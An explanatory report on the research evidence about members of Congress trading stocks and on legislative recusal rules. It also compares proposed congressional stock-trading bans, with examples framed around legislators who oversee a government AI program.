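Members of Congress report their trades, so economists can test whether the shares they buy do better than others available that day. This is easier than proving what one member knew on a particular day, as a prosecutor must. For Congress as a whole, shares bought since 2012 do not seem to have done better. Party leaders may be an exception, but the evidence comes from only twenty people. Companies also seem to get more from the government when powerful legislators own their shares, but it is much harder to show that this ownership is the reason.

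### Abnormal returns

An abnormal return is the return on an investment minus the return on a suitable benchmark over the same period. Suppose a senator buys $100,000 of a chipmaker's shares, which are worth $130,000 a year later. If the whole market rose 10 percent, the senator's abnormal return is 20 percentage points, or $20,000. If other chipmakers of about the same size rose 28 percent, the abnormal return against them is 2 points. Researchers usually give small differences in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so 2 points is 200 basis points.

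Both benchmarks can mislead. A member who likes technology shares will look skilled compared with the whole market in any year when technology does well. But if the comparison is with other chipmakers, a member who bought because of a secret plan to double the government's chip budget may look ordinary, since the news would lift the whole industry.

Some shares also swing more than the market, and a common model adjusts for this. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market beats Treasury bills by 6 points, the share should beat them by 9. If it beats them by 11, the extra 2 points are the abnormal return, which economists call alpha. More elaborate models also adjust for company size, how cheap the shares look and whether they have been rising lately.

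A well-informed seller gets rid of shares that then lag the market, so many studies subtract the return on the shares members sold from the return on the shares they bought. If both sets of shares went on to beat the market by 6 percentage points, the difference is zero, and the members have shown no skill at timing their trades.

### Two famous results from before the STOCK Act

Two studies did a lot to spread the idea that members of Congress are brilliant investors. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) examined senators' trades from 1993 to 1998. The shares senators bought beat the market by 85 basis points a month, according to The Journalist's Resource, and outperformed the shares they sold by about 12 percent a year. *Abnormal returns from the common stock investments of Members* (Ziobrowski, Boyd and colleagues,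 2011) applied the same methods to more than 16,000 trades by about 300 representatives between 1985 and 2001. The shares representatives bought beat the market by 55 basis points a month, or about 6 percent a year.

Eggers and Hainmueller (2013) accepted these numbers in *Capitol Losses* but disputed what they meant. The 12 percent was the largest of eight estimates in the Senate study, and at most three of the eight were statistically significant. That estimate weighted trades by dollar value and senators by portfolio size, so a few active investors dominated the result. Four senators made nearly half the trades. Other weightings gave returns about half as large, which could easily have been due to chance.

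The House result is weaker still. The 6 percent figure covers only purchases, and the shares that representatives sold later did just as well as the ones they bought. Eggers and Hainmueller add that the researchers refused to share the data from either study, so anyone checking the results would have to transcribe thousands of disclosure forms.

This criticism means that the widely cited 12 percent figure was never good evidence about the 96 senators other than these four. It leaves open whether the four were lucky or had inside information.

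Eggers and Hainmueller also collected 48,309 trades from 2004 to 2008 and found no sign of good timing. They then tried to work out what members actually earned, which earlier researchers had not done. The usual method assumes that a member holds every purchase for exactly a year, but members typically replaced only about 23 percent of their portfolios in a year, and most of what they owned never showed up as a trade. So they started from each member's year-end holdings and worked backward, day by day. An investment of $100 in the average member's portfolio at the start of 2004 would have been worth $69 at the end of 2008, after the crash, compared with $80 in an index fund. After the usual adjustments, members lagged the market by about 2.8 percent a year.

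Members can earn poor returns on average and still profit from some of what they know. Eggers and Hainmueller (2014), in *Political Capital*, found that members' investments in companies with which they had political connections, especially local ones, generally did better than their other investments. Some of this may come simply from knowing a local employer, but the finding still weighs against reading the first paper as proof that political contacts are worthless to an investor.

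### Trades since the STOCK Act

Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2020), in *Relief Rally*, compared 4,378 stock purchases and 3,881 sales by senators between 2012 and 2018 with shares in companies of similar size in the same industry. The purchases lagged by 11 basis points after one month, 28 after three and 17 after six. Only the three-month gap, which amounts to $42 on a $15,000 purchase, was statistically significant. The 74 purchases of $250,000 or more did worst, lagging by 3.9 percent over six months, although a senator with valuable inside information would presumably invest heavily.

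The published version, *Do senators and house members beat the stock market?* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2022), added the House and covered trades up to late 2020. Sacerdote told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that members do about average. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) extended the data to 2023 and included members' immediate families. On average, their portfolios matched the market at best. Chen and Sacerdote's explanation is that members tend to follow analysts' recommendations and trade in line with the mood of small investors on social media.

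A student thesis, *Trading on the Hill*, found that shares bought by House members between 2020 and 2024 lagged over the 20 and 40 days after the purchases became public. This is evidence against copying members' trades once they are disclosed. It is weaker evidence about whether members trade on what they know, since a member who bought on nonpublic information might have profited before reporting the purchase.

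The STOCK Act may explain part of the difference between the older and newer results. Senators made 7,582 trades in 2010 and 2,475 in 2015, according to a count by Craig Holman that Belmont and colleagues cite. Karadas (2019), in *Trading on Private Information*, found that the trades of powerful Republicans earned abnormal returns of more than 35 percent a year between 2004 and 2010, and that these returns disappeared after the law passed. The 35 percent figure is based on holding each share for one week, so the gain in that week is only about 0.6 percent, or $600 on $100,000. If these members were using private information that was valuable only briefly, a study that follows each trade for a year could easily miss the gain. But dividing Congress by party, power and experience produces many small groups, and one of them will often have done well by luck.

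Averages can also mix careful traders with careless ones. Congress dropped the requirement to file trade reports electronically in 2013, so members may still file on paper, and the House posts those reports as scanned images that a computer cannot easily search. For *Unreadable Political Trades*, Dong, Xu and Yu (2026) had research assistants type out 1,581 of these scanned reports from House members and compared them with 3,532 electronic ones. Purchases in the scanned reports earned 33 to 41 basis points more over the next month or two. They were also larger and more often made by spouses or children.

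The study's explanation is that members file on paper to hide their best trades. But rich households whose brokers make dozens of trades a month may also find it easier to submit a printed list, and their brokers may be better than most. The extra return is about $50 to $62 on a $15,000 purchase, which seems small for trades based on valuable private information. Belmont and colleagues suspected the same of senators but found that purchases reported on paper did no better than the others.

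The best evidence that senators used a briefing comes from early 2020. After a Senate health committee briefing on the coronavirus on January 24, senators made 121 sales and 61 purchases just before the market crashed. By March 27, the shares they had sold had trailed the market by 9.2 percentage points, and those they had bought by 3.6 points. But these figures don't show whether senators traded on the briefing or on what they read in the newspapers, and prosecutors could not establish this in Richard Burr's case either.

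### Party leaders

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, studied members of Congress who became Speaker, floor leader, whip or caucus chair. Between 1995 and 2021, 47 people held these posts, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, and 20 of them traded shares both before and after their promotion. Wei and Zhou matched each of the 20 to an ordinary member of the same party and chamber, of similar age and length of service. Both groups invested rather badly before the promotions. Afterward the leaders beat their matches by 47 percentage points a year, while the matches did not improve.

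That is several times what executives earn by trading their own companies' shares, which is an abnormal return of about 6 to 7 percent a year according to an estimate cited in *The Amendment of the Stock Act and the Prices of Stocks*. Even allowing for differences in method, it is hard to believe that House leaders normally know that much more about a company than the people who run it. With only twenty leaders, one or two households that traded often and bought the right technology shares could account for much of the gap. Eggers and Hainmueller found that members with party or committee leadership posts lagged the market, as other members did, though they used a broader definition of leadership and only five years of data.

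The pattern of trades that Wei and Zhou describe in *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025) is more persuasive than the 47 points. Leaders did better when their own party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. Companies whose shares they sold were more likely to face an investigation or hearing in the following months, which was not true of the same people's sales before their promotion. Leaders also anticipated company news that executives would have known in advance, such as a rise in dividends, but not unexpected outside events, such as lawsuits. Their returns were especially high on companies that had given to their campaigns or were based in their home states.

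Neither luck nor a better broker would normally produce this pattern. It is consistent with some leaders trading on what they learn from colleagues and executives. The true advantage is probably much smaller than 47 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

These twenty leaders may be a better guide than the average member to how legislators on a small committee overseeing an AI program would trade. The committee's chair would control its agenda, and suppliers' executives would be eager to talk to them. Most members of Congress have neither advantage when they buy shares in a company.

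### Companies that a member's own committee oversees

Belmont and colleagues tested whether senators trade on what they know by matching Senate committees to industries. A member of the energy committee who bought shares in a drilling company, for example, would count as a match. Only 6.5 percent of trades were matches. Purchases in matched industries did slightly better than other purchases, but not by enough to rule out chance.

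One result was suspicious. With larger trades weighted more heavily, the shares that senators sold in industries their committees oversaw lagged by 5.7 percent over the following year, as they might if senators had sold after hearing bad news in committee. But the result rests on 240 sales and was one of 24 tests, about one of which would look significant by chance even if senators had no inside information. Eggers and Hainmueller found that members of the most powerful committees did slightly better on their investments than other members between 2004 and 2008, but that difference could also be chance.

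Recent work has contributed more to methods than to findings. In *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning*, Roodman, Sy and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to predict which trades by members of Congress would beat the S&P 500, using data that included committee seats, lobbying and campaign contributions. In preliminary tests over long periods, it did better than simpler models that ignored the network of connections between members and companies. Such a model might help investigators decide which trades to examine first, but a trade can beat the index without being based on private information.

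Matching committees to industries also works poorly for AI programs. A researcher who links the Armed Services Committee only to makers of aircraft and missiles will classify a member's purchase of Nvidia shares after a classified briefing as unrelated to the committee's work.

### How much insider trading an average can hide

The null results do not rule out informed trading, because a few informed trades would be hard to detect among thousands of ordinary ones. In Belmont and colleagues' data, senators' purchases beat similar shares by 0.34 percentage points after a year, with a margin of error of about 0.65 points.

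If one purchase in a hundred had been based on a secret and had earned an abnormal return of 20 points, those 44 purchases, about six a year, would have raised the average by only 0.2 points, too little to detect in the results. Even three in a hundred would have raised it by 0.6 points, which is still within the margin of error.

Sacerdote, who worked on several of the studies that found nothing, accepts this limit. "You cannot rule out that there's some serious insider trading going on," he told the New York Times, according to Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes* (2022). His research is good evidence against the idea that most members get rich by trading on secrets, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular overseer does. Six improper trades a year would be a serious problem if they all came from the same twelve-member committee.

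### Shares and government contracts

All this concerns unfair trading profit. To look for biased judgment, researchers have to compare what members own with what the government does.

Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, examined members' shareholdings, campaign contributions and federal contracts together. He starts from the premise that a company and a politician cannot write an enforceable contract to exchange favors, so either could take what it wanted and give nothing back. If the politician owns shares in the company, each has some reason to trust the other, because the politician gains when the company wins business.

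Members owned more shares in companies that contributed to their campaigns than in other companies. Companies where ownership and contributions were most closely linked received more government contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing to them and lost future contracts.

The result about sales is the most useful because it helps separate the effect of owning shares from other reasons for favoring a company. A member's ideology and home state don't change when they sell their shares. If those were the only reasons the company had been getting contracts, the sale should have made no difference.

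The order of events could also reflect insider trading rather than favoritism. A member who hears that a company is about to lose its contracts has a strong reason to sell first, and the company might then see little point in giving money to someone who can no longer help it. In that case, the expected loss of contracts caused the sale. Tahoun's results also concern shares and campaign money together, so they are weaker evidence about a member who owns shares but takes no money from the company.

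Wei and Zhou's findings are similarly hard to interpret. Companies whose shares leaders bought won more federal business over the next one or two years, including a higher share of contracts awarded without competition. Either the leaders steered work toward companies they held shares in, or they knew which companies were about to get it. The first would hurt taxpayers, and the second would hurt the investors who sold to the leaders too cheaply.

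Companies whose shares leaders sold did not lose contracts to the same degree that companies whose shares they bought gained them, which is slight evidence for steering. If leaders were only forecasting, their sales might predict bad years as well as their purchases predicted good ones. A leader who steers work has no particular reason to punish a company after selling its shares. But people also sell shares to pay for houses and divorces, so sales are usually a noisier signal than purchases.

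Comparing the same person before and after a promotion rules out some rival explanations, since a new leader usually keeps the same home state and much the same opinions. But campaign money and lobbying tend to increase with power, so they remain possible explanations. A new whip can also do more for companies back home, and would want to even without owning shares in them.

### Votes

District interests are the biggest obstacle to measuring the effect of shares on votes. Suppose a senator owns $500,000 of shares in a chipmaker with a large factory in the senator's state, and votes for chip subsidies. The senator would almost certainly have voted the same way without the shares.

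Home-state interests influence senators' votes enough that those votes can help predict share returns. Cohen, Diether and Malloy, whose work Belmont and colleagues describe, used senators' votes on bills affecting industries important to their states to judge whether each bill was good or bad for the industry. An investor who bought shares in the industries judged to gain from newly passed bills, and bet against those judged to lose, would have earned an abnormal return of 92 basis points a month. The researchers measured senators' interests by their states' economies, so they didn't need data on personal portfolios.

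Votes on financial regulation are especially hard to interpret. When Congress voted to rescue the banks in 2008, a member who owned bank shares had an obvious personal reason to vote yes. But that member might also have had bank employees in the district and bank executives among their donors, and many people who owned no bank shares thought the alternative was a depression.

Researchers can adjust for party, past voting record, local jobs and donations, but only as well as they can measure them. A better method is to follow one member over time and see whether their votes change after they buy or sell. Even then, a member who becomes convinced that AI will transform the economy may buy Nvidia shares and vote for AI spending for the same reason, without either causing the other. A cleaner test would use a change in holdings that the member did not choose, such as an inheritance. If a law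 made every member sell by a fixed date, researchers could also compare how the former owners voted before and after selling.

Wei and Zhou found that after a leader bought shares in a company, the leader's party became more likely to vote for bills that helped the company and against bills that would hurt it. Presumably, few rank-and-file members know or care what their leaders own, so any influence would have to come from the leader's power over which bills reach the floor and how the party votes on them. But whips count votes in advance, so a leader who expects a bill to pass can buy shares in a company that will benefit. The party's votes will then match the purchase even though the leader did nothing to change them.

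Dong and colleagues found that trading is also linked to cosponsorship. In the months before twelve large spending acts, pairs of House members who filed their disclosures on paper were more likely than other pairs to have traded the same shares. The pairs that had traded the same shares went on to cosponsor about six more bills together in the 180 days after an act passed. The study adjusted for shared committees, shared states and the total amount of trading. It could not adjust for everything that makes two politicians talk to each other, and friends may well both share stock tips and cosponsor each other's bills.

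Legislators' shareholdings could plausibly change their votes, but none of these studies has fully isolated the effect. The evidence on contracts is somewhat stronger.

### Hearings, subpoenas and questions

Legislators overseeing an AI program would do most of that work between votes. Researchers have records of investment returns, contracts, roll-call votes and cosponsorships that they can count, but no record of the questions members decide not to ask.

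These studies come closest to the problem with the finding that investigations and hearings tend to follow leaders' stock sales. Wei and Zhou think the leaders sold because they knew trouble was coming. But a leader may also have discouraged a hearing while owning the shares and stopped after selling them, which would produce the same pattern.

To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know which companies deserved a hearing. One could, for example, take forty contractors with serious cost overruns and check whether the committee was less likely to investigate those whose stock its members owned. This would still be tricky because members tend to own stock in large, famous companies, which attract more hearings anyway. Favoritism could offset that extra attention and leave no difference to find.

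Public questioning is easier to study because transcripts show who asked what, though it may also be where shareholdings influence legislators least. Katie Britt was hard on Jensen Huang despite her husband's Nvidia trades, but a senator at a televised hearing in the middle of a scandal has good reason to sound tough. A member who decides in a closed session not to ask for a second set of safety tests doesn't face that pressure, and there would be no public transcript of the session.

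## When must a legislator step aside?

A legislature can keep members out of decisions in which they have a financial stake, even if nobody can prove that owning shares affects how they decide. The House of Representatives has had a rule on this since 1789, but in practice members of Congress judge for themselves whether to step aside, and owning shares in a government supplier almost never obliges them to.

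### House Rule III

Rule III, clause 1 of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* requires members of the U.S. House to vote on every question unless they have "a direct personal or pecuniary interest in the event of such question", where "event" means outcome. The House has found the duty to vote impracticable to enforce, so members can sit out a vote whether or not they have a conflict. The exception has little practical effect because Speakers have interpreted it so that it can't stop a member who wants to vote.

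In one or two early cases, the Speaker decided that a member should not vote because of a personal interest. On every other occasion, as recently as 2009, the Speaker has left that decision to the member. Speakers have also said they have no power to take away a member's constitutional right to vote, and most precedents suggest that the House lacks that power too.

Under the precedents, an interest must also affect the member directly, and not as one of a class of people. When the House once had to settle a question that affected several members' titles to their seats, each of them abstained on his own case and then voted on the identical cases of the others.

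Suppose a member's household holds $500,000 of a chipmaker's shares, and the House votes on a program that will buy the company's chips. Many other people own the same shares, and the program would benefit them all in proportion to their holdings. The member therefore has only a class interest, as would a member with $50 million of the shares. If the household owned 10 percent of a small AI company, and the program bought only that company's product, the interest would look much more direct. But the member would still decide whether it was, and if a colleague objected, the Speaker would usually answer that the decision belongs to the member.

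### The Senate's rules

Rule XII in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress* allows senators to decline to vote, in committee or on the floor, on any matter where they believe voting would be a conflict of interest. It does not require them to abstain, even when they believe they have a conflict.

Another rule deals with using office for personal gain. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* summarizes it as a ban on knowingly using an official position to introduce or help pass legislation if "a principal purpose" is to benefit the senator, the senator's immediate family or a limited class to which they belong. In the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*, the ban applies if a principal purpose is to further *only* those interests, an important limit that the summary leaves out.

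The rule allows a senator who owns chipmaker shares to sponsor a law that funds an AI program, because the law has purposes other than the senator's profit, such as building the AI. The rule also concerns helping legislation to pass, which a senator is not obviously doing by fighting a cut to the chip order or talking the chair out of issuing a subpoena. It would probably apply to a senator who wrote a bill to pay a family company, but not to most of what a senator with shares might do while overseeing an AI program.

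Neither rule demands much. The Senate's ethics manual, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, says senators need not disqualify themselves from voting on issues that generally affect their personal finances. The *House Ethics Manual* (2022), from the House Ethics Committee, contains almost the same sentence for representatives. A criminal recusal law applies to the executive-branch officials who buy the chips, but not to the members who fund the purchase.

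### Why Congress rejected mandatory recusal

The House Ethics Committee gives two reasons why the House decided against making members step aside. The first is that barring a member from voting leaves the member's constituents without a vote on that issue. The second is that members share economic interests with their constituents, who may have elected them to serve those interests. The committee also uses the second reason to argue against making members sell their assets. A House commission concluded in 1977 that disclosure and "the discipline of the electoral process" were the best way to deter conflicts of interest involving investments.

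These are good reasons to let a farmer from a farming district vote on crop insurance, but they are much weaker for a member who owns Nvidia shares. Voters rarely elect a representative to protect the representative's own technology investments, and a district with a chip factory would have the same interest in the program even if its member sold every share. The commission was also thinking of votes that constituents could read about before the next election.

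### Stricter legislatures

By 2011 virtually every US state had some kind of recusal law, and many required officials to abstain whenever they had a conflict, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011). State legislatures' rules for their own members differ a lot. An Oregon Senate rule requires members to announce an actual or potential conflict on the floor or in committee. In one state house, a member who files a statement of personal financial interest no longer has to vote, according to *Conflict of Interest-Related Recusal Provisions*, a compilation by the National Conference of State Legislatures.

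Alaska legislators have needed their colleagues' unanimous permission to abstain, and they have rarely if ever received it, according to a review published by the Alaska Legislature. Some state their conflict and then vote, while others leave the chamber. The requirement helps keep constituents represented in votes, but it can push members with a conflict to vote when they would rather not.

Nevada has gone furthest in the other direction. The version of its law that reached the Supreme Court bars public officers from voting on a matter, or arguing for or against it, if a private commitment to someone else would materially affect the judgment of a reasonable person in their position. This covers commitments to relatives, household members, employers, close business partners and anyone in a "substantially similar" relationship with the officer. A state ethics commission applies the test, regardless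 of whether the officer feels unbiased.

If a Nevada official's husband would lose $40,000 from a cut to a chip order, the commission might well decide that the official had to abstain, although it might also consider that other shareholders would lose just as much in proportion. The official could ask the commission for confidential advice beforehand. It must answer within 45 days, but that may be too late for a committee vote called for the following week. The maximum fine for a first willful violation was $5,000, according to the Nevada Supreme Court's *Carrigan v. Nev. Comm'n on Ethics* (2013).

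Canada's House of Commons also has standing orders that disallow the vote of a member with a direct financial interest in the question, and its conflict-of-interest code keeps the member out of the debate. But the code exempts matters of general application and interests that a member shares with a broad class of the public, so a member with shares in a large chipmaker might still be able to vote on a national AI program. The UK House of Commons relies more on members declaring their interests when they speak. Under a Speaker's ruling from 1811, a financial interest does not disqualify a member from voting on a matter of state policy, which a government AI program would surely be.

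### Recusal and free speech

Nevada's law reached the US Supreme Court after Michael Carrigan, a city councilman in Sparks, voted to approve a hotel and casino project called the Lazy 8. His old friend Carlos Vasquez was managing his reelection campaign for free, the third Carrigan campaign he had run. The project's backers were also paying Vasquez $10,000 a month to lobby the council.

The city attorney had told Carrigan that he only needed to disclose the friendship, since he did not stand to gain or lose money himself. Carrigan disclosed it and voted. The ethics commission censured him but did not fine him, because he had relied on that advice.

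Carrigan argued that the First Amendment protects a legislator's vote as speech, and Nevada's highest court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices, relied mainly on history. The House adopted its first recusal rule within a week of achieving a quorum in 1789, and the members bound by it later approved the First Amendment without noting any inconsistency. Scalia also reasoned that the power to vote belongs to the people, and that a legislator votes "as trustee for his constituents, not as a prerogative of personal power."

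Justice Samuel Alito accepted the history but thought it absurd to deny that votes express views. He mentioned John Quincy Adams, who is said to have lost his Senate seat because he voted for a trade embargo in 1807. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined Scalia's opinion but worried about the reason for the censure. He wrote that people help candidates whose opinions they share, so forcing legislators to abstain on their supporters' causes could discourage political speech. The Court did not decide that question. The case then returned to the Nevada Supreme Court, which ruled that the law did not violate freedom of association and was not too vague, but its decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

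A recusal rule for members of Congress who own shares in a supplier would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge. A rule for members who received campaign help from a supplier would be less likely to survive, because of Kennedy's concern.

The case also weakens the constitutional reason that Speakers have given for leaving the decision to members. If a vote is not a member's personal right, it is harder to argue that the House cannot withhold it from a member with a conflict. Scalia treated the House rule of 1789 as decisive evidence that legislatures may do this, although the House had long since stopped enforcing the rule against unwilling members. But the Court was ruling on a state law and did not decide what Congress may do to its own members.

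### A committee split 8 to 7

Suppose a committee that oversees an AI program has eight members from the majority party and seven from the minority. If three majority members step aside, the minority takes control, 7 to 5. Even one recusal can stop the majority, because it leaves the parties tied at 7 to 7, and in Congress a tied motion fails.

Three is a realistic number. About one member of Congress in five has a household stake in the AI industry, so a committee of 15 chosen at random would have about three such members. If all three stepped aside, and each of the 15 members was equally likely to be among them, the chances would be as follows:

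| Majority members among the three | Split that remains (majority to minority) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 4 | 8% |
| One | 7 to 5 | 37% |
| Two | 6 to 6 | 43% |
| Three | 5 to 7 | 12% |

About 55 percent of the time, the majority party would lose its ability to win a party-line vote, even though no one had changed their mind or lost an election.

A legislator can also profit by stepping aside. Suppose all eight majority members want to cut the program's chip order and all seven minority members want to keep it. One of the eight is the shareholder from the earlier example, whose household would lose $40,000 if the cut passed. If that member votes for the cut, it passes 8 to 7. If the member steps aside, the vote is tied, the cut fails and the household avoids the loss, and the member may also get credit for behaving well.

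Recusal has this problem on any committee of this size. If everyone else is present, a motion needs eight of the other 14 votes whether the member opposes it or steps aside. Recusal can stop a member from casting the deciding vote to double the chip order, but the member's absence still has the same effect as a vote against a cut.

Members would also have a strong reason not to declare a conflict if doing so could give the other party control of the committee. Their party's leaders would want them to conclude that they had no conflict, and the present rules let members decide that for themselves. Giving the decision to an outside body, as Nevada does, would help. But the minority would then have good reason to file complaints against majority members, because getting them disqualified could give it control.

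Suppliers could also exploit a law as broad as Nevada's. Carrigan had a conflict because the casino's backers were paying his campaign manager. A chipmaker might try to keep a hostile legislator from voting by hiring that legislator's campaign manager as a consultant. A rule limited to financial holdings would be harder to abuse this way, because legislators and their families choose what they own.

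Recusal harms constituents less in committee than on the floor. An average House district has about 760,000 people, so three recusals would leave about 2.3 million without their representative's vote. But 420 of the 435 districts would have no seat on a 15-member House committee, and a member who steps aside in committee can still vote when the bill reaches the floor.

### Substitutes and wider recusal

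The committee could avoid the change of control by using substitutes. If each party named a replacement without a financial stake whenever one of its members stepped aside, the split would stay at 8 to 7. A party would then lose much less when a member declared a conflict, and stepping aside would no longer defeat the cut in the example, as long as the replacement supported it.

A substitute might not have read the program's documents, though, and would need time to catch up. Whoever picked the substitutes would also gain some power. A party leader could encourage an independent-minded member to declare a conflict of interest and then replace them with someone more obedient.

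If a member owned shares in the program's main supplier, the substitute might attend so many sessions that they effectively replaced the member. Selling the shares or giving up the committee seat would be simpler. The U.S. House of Representatives has a precedent for the latter, in which a member submitted their resignation from a committee because of a disqualifying personal interest.

Recusal could also extend beyond votes. House Rule III covers only voting, and Nevada's law lets officials with a conflict help consider a matter if they don't argue for or against it. An overseer could follow either rule and still attend every briefing, question the witnesses and help choose which documents to demand. Thomas Jefferson's rule for the Senate, which he wrote down in 1801, was broader and required a member with a private interest in a question "to withdraw".

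The Senate already bars members of its ethics committee from taking part in inquiries into their own conduct, their staff's conduct or complaints they filed, according to the Congressional Record (2013). The ban also covers the committee's conclusions and recommendations in those inquiries. Members may disqualify themselves from any other inquiry.

A member of an AI committee who owns Nvidia shares might have to stay out of an inquiry into why the company delivered its chips late. The member would then have no part in the subpoenas or the final report, and would not attend briefings that could be useful for trading. The committee would need to know before the first briefing what its members own, but their annual financial disclosures may be many months out of date.

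Stepping aside would work less well for an inquiry into whether the program needed so many chips. The answer would affect every chipmaker and probably the cloud and power companies too, so several members might have to leave. Stepping aside also wouldn't help if a chair who owns the shares decided not to open an inquiry, because there would be no proceeding to leave.

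## What would the proposed stock bans change?

Several bills in Congress would make members sell their shares, so that they never have to step aside because they own stock in a supplier. The bill that got furthest, H.R. 7008, would instead let members keep the shares they have in public companies but stop them from buying more. The House passed it in July 2026, but none of these bills had become law by December 5, 2026.

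### The votes so far

H.R. 7008, the Stop Insider Trading Act, passed the House on July 22 by 232 votes to 198. Thirteen Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Other Democrats complained that it let members keep owning stocks or that it left out the president. Republicans had also attached an unrelated requirement that voters show photo ID. Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that the bill failed its first procedural vote in the Senate on September 30. Senate Democrats objected to the voter ID requirement and said the trading limits were too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades* (2026).

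House Republican leaders brought back a similar bill on December 1 but withdrew it the same day. Several of their members were holding out for a complete ban that also covered the White House, according to Raw Story's *GOP hardliners reject Mike Johnson's stock trading bill in humiliating defeat* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Three days later the sponsor, Bryan Steil, introduced a revision that also covers the president, the vice president and Supreme Court justices. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *New GOP Stock Trading Bill Covers President and Justices* (2026), reported that he had not toughened the other parts critics disliked. Republicans planned a House vote for the following week, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026), so there is no result yet.

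The stricter bills have made less progress. H.R. 5106, from a bipartisan House group, would make members sell their stocks within months. It stalled when Democratic leaders insisted that any ban also cover the president and vice president, as their own H.R. 6731 does. S. 1498, which would also ban ownership, got through a Senate committee in 2025 and then stalled. H.R. 1756 deals only with investments in defense contractors.

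Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably be the next Speaker, has promised that they will then pass "a comprehensive stock trading ban" for both chambers. More than 50 newly elected Democrats want to move faster and have asked their leaders to use the first day of the new Congress to adopt a House rule against trading, as Murray (2026) reported in *New US House Democrats reinforce push for congressional stock-trading ban*.

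The House can adopt a rule without the Senate or the president, but the rule would bind only representatives, and the next House could drop it. If Congress created a joint committee to oversee an AGI project, the senators on it could keep trading. A law could cover everyone on the committee, but Trump opposes the stricter approach, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Five bills compared

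The terms below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service. The H.R. 7008 column also applies to the December revision, except where differences are noted.

| | H.R. 7008 | H.R. 5106 | H.R. 6731 | S. 1498 | H.R. 1756 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Banned for shares in public companies | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned for defense contractors |
| Keeping existing shares | Allowed | Banned after 180 days (90 for new members) | Banned after 180 days (90 for new members) | Banned | Banned after 120 days for defense contractors |
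| Selling | Allowed with at least 7 days' public notice | Required | Required | Required | Required for defense contractors |
| Family | Spouse and dependent children, with exceptions for their work | Spouse and dependent children, except pay from an employer | Spouse and dependent children, except pay from an employer | Spouse and dependent children, with exceptions for pay and work | Spouse and dependent children |
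| Blind trusts | Exempts any trust over which the family has no authority | Prohibited | Contents must go | No new ones, and existing contents must go | Prohibited |
| Exempt funds | Widely diversified public funds | Widely held, diversified public funds | Widely held funds | Diversified mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | Widely held funds not concentrated in defense contractors |
| Penalty | $2,000 or 10% of the trade, whichever is larger, plus the gain | 10% of the asset's value, plus any profit | 10% of the asset's value, plus any profit | One month's pay or 10% of the asset's value, whichever is larger | Up to $50,000 per violation |
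| Officials | Congress; the revision adds the president, vice president and justices | Congress | Congress, president and vice president | Congress and other elected federal officials | Congress |

The proposed penalties are much heavier than today's. A member who bought $500,000 of shares in breach of H.R. 7008 would have to sell them and pay $50,000 plus any gain. Today, the late fee for failing to report the same purchase starts at $200. H.R. 7008, H.R. 5106 and H.R. 6731 would also stop members from paying these penalties out of campaign or office funds.

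### One household under each bill

A member's household might hold $300,000 of Nvidia shares, $100,000 in a semiconductor fund and $200,000 in a broad index fund. The member's spouse might also have a stake in the private AI startup where the spouse works. If Nvidia makes up 21 percent of the semiconductor fund and 7 percent of the index fund, the household has $335,000 in Nvidia altogether. An 8 percent fall in Nvidia's share price would cost the household $26,800.

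| Bill | Nvidia shares | Semiconductor fund | Index fund | Startup stake | Loss if Nvidia falls 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7008 and its revision | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | $26,800 |
| H.R. 5106 | Sell | Probably sell | Keep | Probably keep | $1,120 |
| H.R. 6731 | Sell | Unclear | Keep | Probably keep | $1,120 or $2,800 |
| S. 1498 | Sell | Probably sell | Keep | Probably keep | $1,120 |
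| H.R. 1756 | Sell if Nvidia counts as a defense contractor | Probably keep | Keep | Sell if the startup counts as one | $2,800 or $26,800 |

H.R. 7008 would leave this household's current conflict of interest unchanged. The bill would help by stopping the member from buying more Nvidia shares after a briefing about a bigger chip order. But the member could still sell after hearing bad news, with a week's notice, and would still have $26,800 at stake in the committee's decision if they kept their shares. People could also buy shares before the ban applied to them. A candidate who won in November could buy Nvidia in December and take their seat in January, and current members could keep buying for 180 days after the bill became law.

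The semiconductor fund is a harder case. Ethics rules for the executive branch treat a fund as diversified only if it has no stated policy of concentrating on one industry, and a semiconductor fund would fail that test. H.R. 5106 and S. 1498 require diversification, so the household would probably have to sell. The summary of H.R. 6731 mentions only "widely held" funds. If that phrase means the same as it does in the disclosure law, the household could keep a semiconductor fund that trades on an exchange. H.R. 7008 makes an exception for funds that concentrate on the United States or the member's own state, but apparently not for those that concentrate on an industry. Under that bill, the household could probably keep its fund but not add to it.

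Under H.R. 1756, the outcome depends on whether Nvidia itself has performed a contract for the Defense Department in the past five years. Selling chips to a server company that then sells servers to the Pentagon might not count.

The startup stake is the most troubling asset, and the four general bills would probably not cover it. H.R. 7008 covers only shares in public companies, so the household could keep its stake in the startup and buy more. The other three exempt interests in small businesses and shares that a spouse receives as pay. These exemptions make sense for a family hardware store, but the startup could win a contract from the state AGI project. If that contract raised the startup's value tenfold, a stake worth $50,000 on paper would gain $450,000, about 17 times what the household would lose from the fall in Nvidia's shares.

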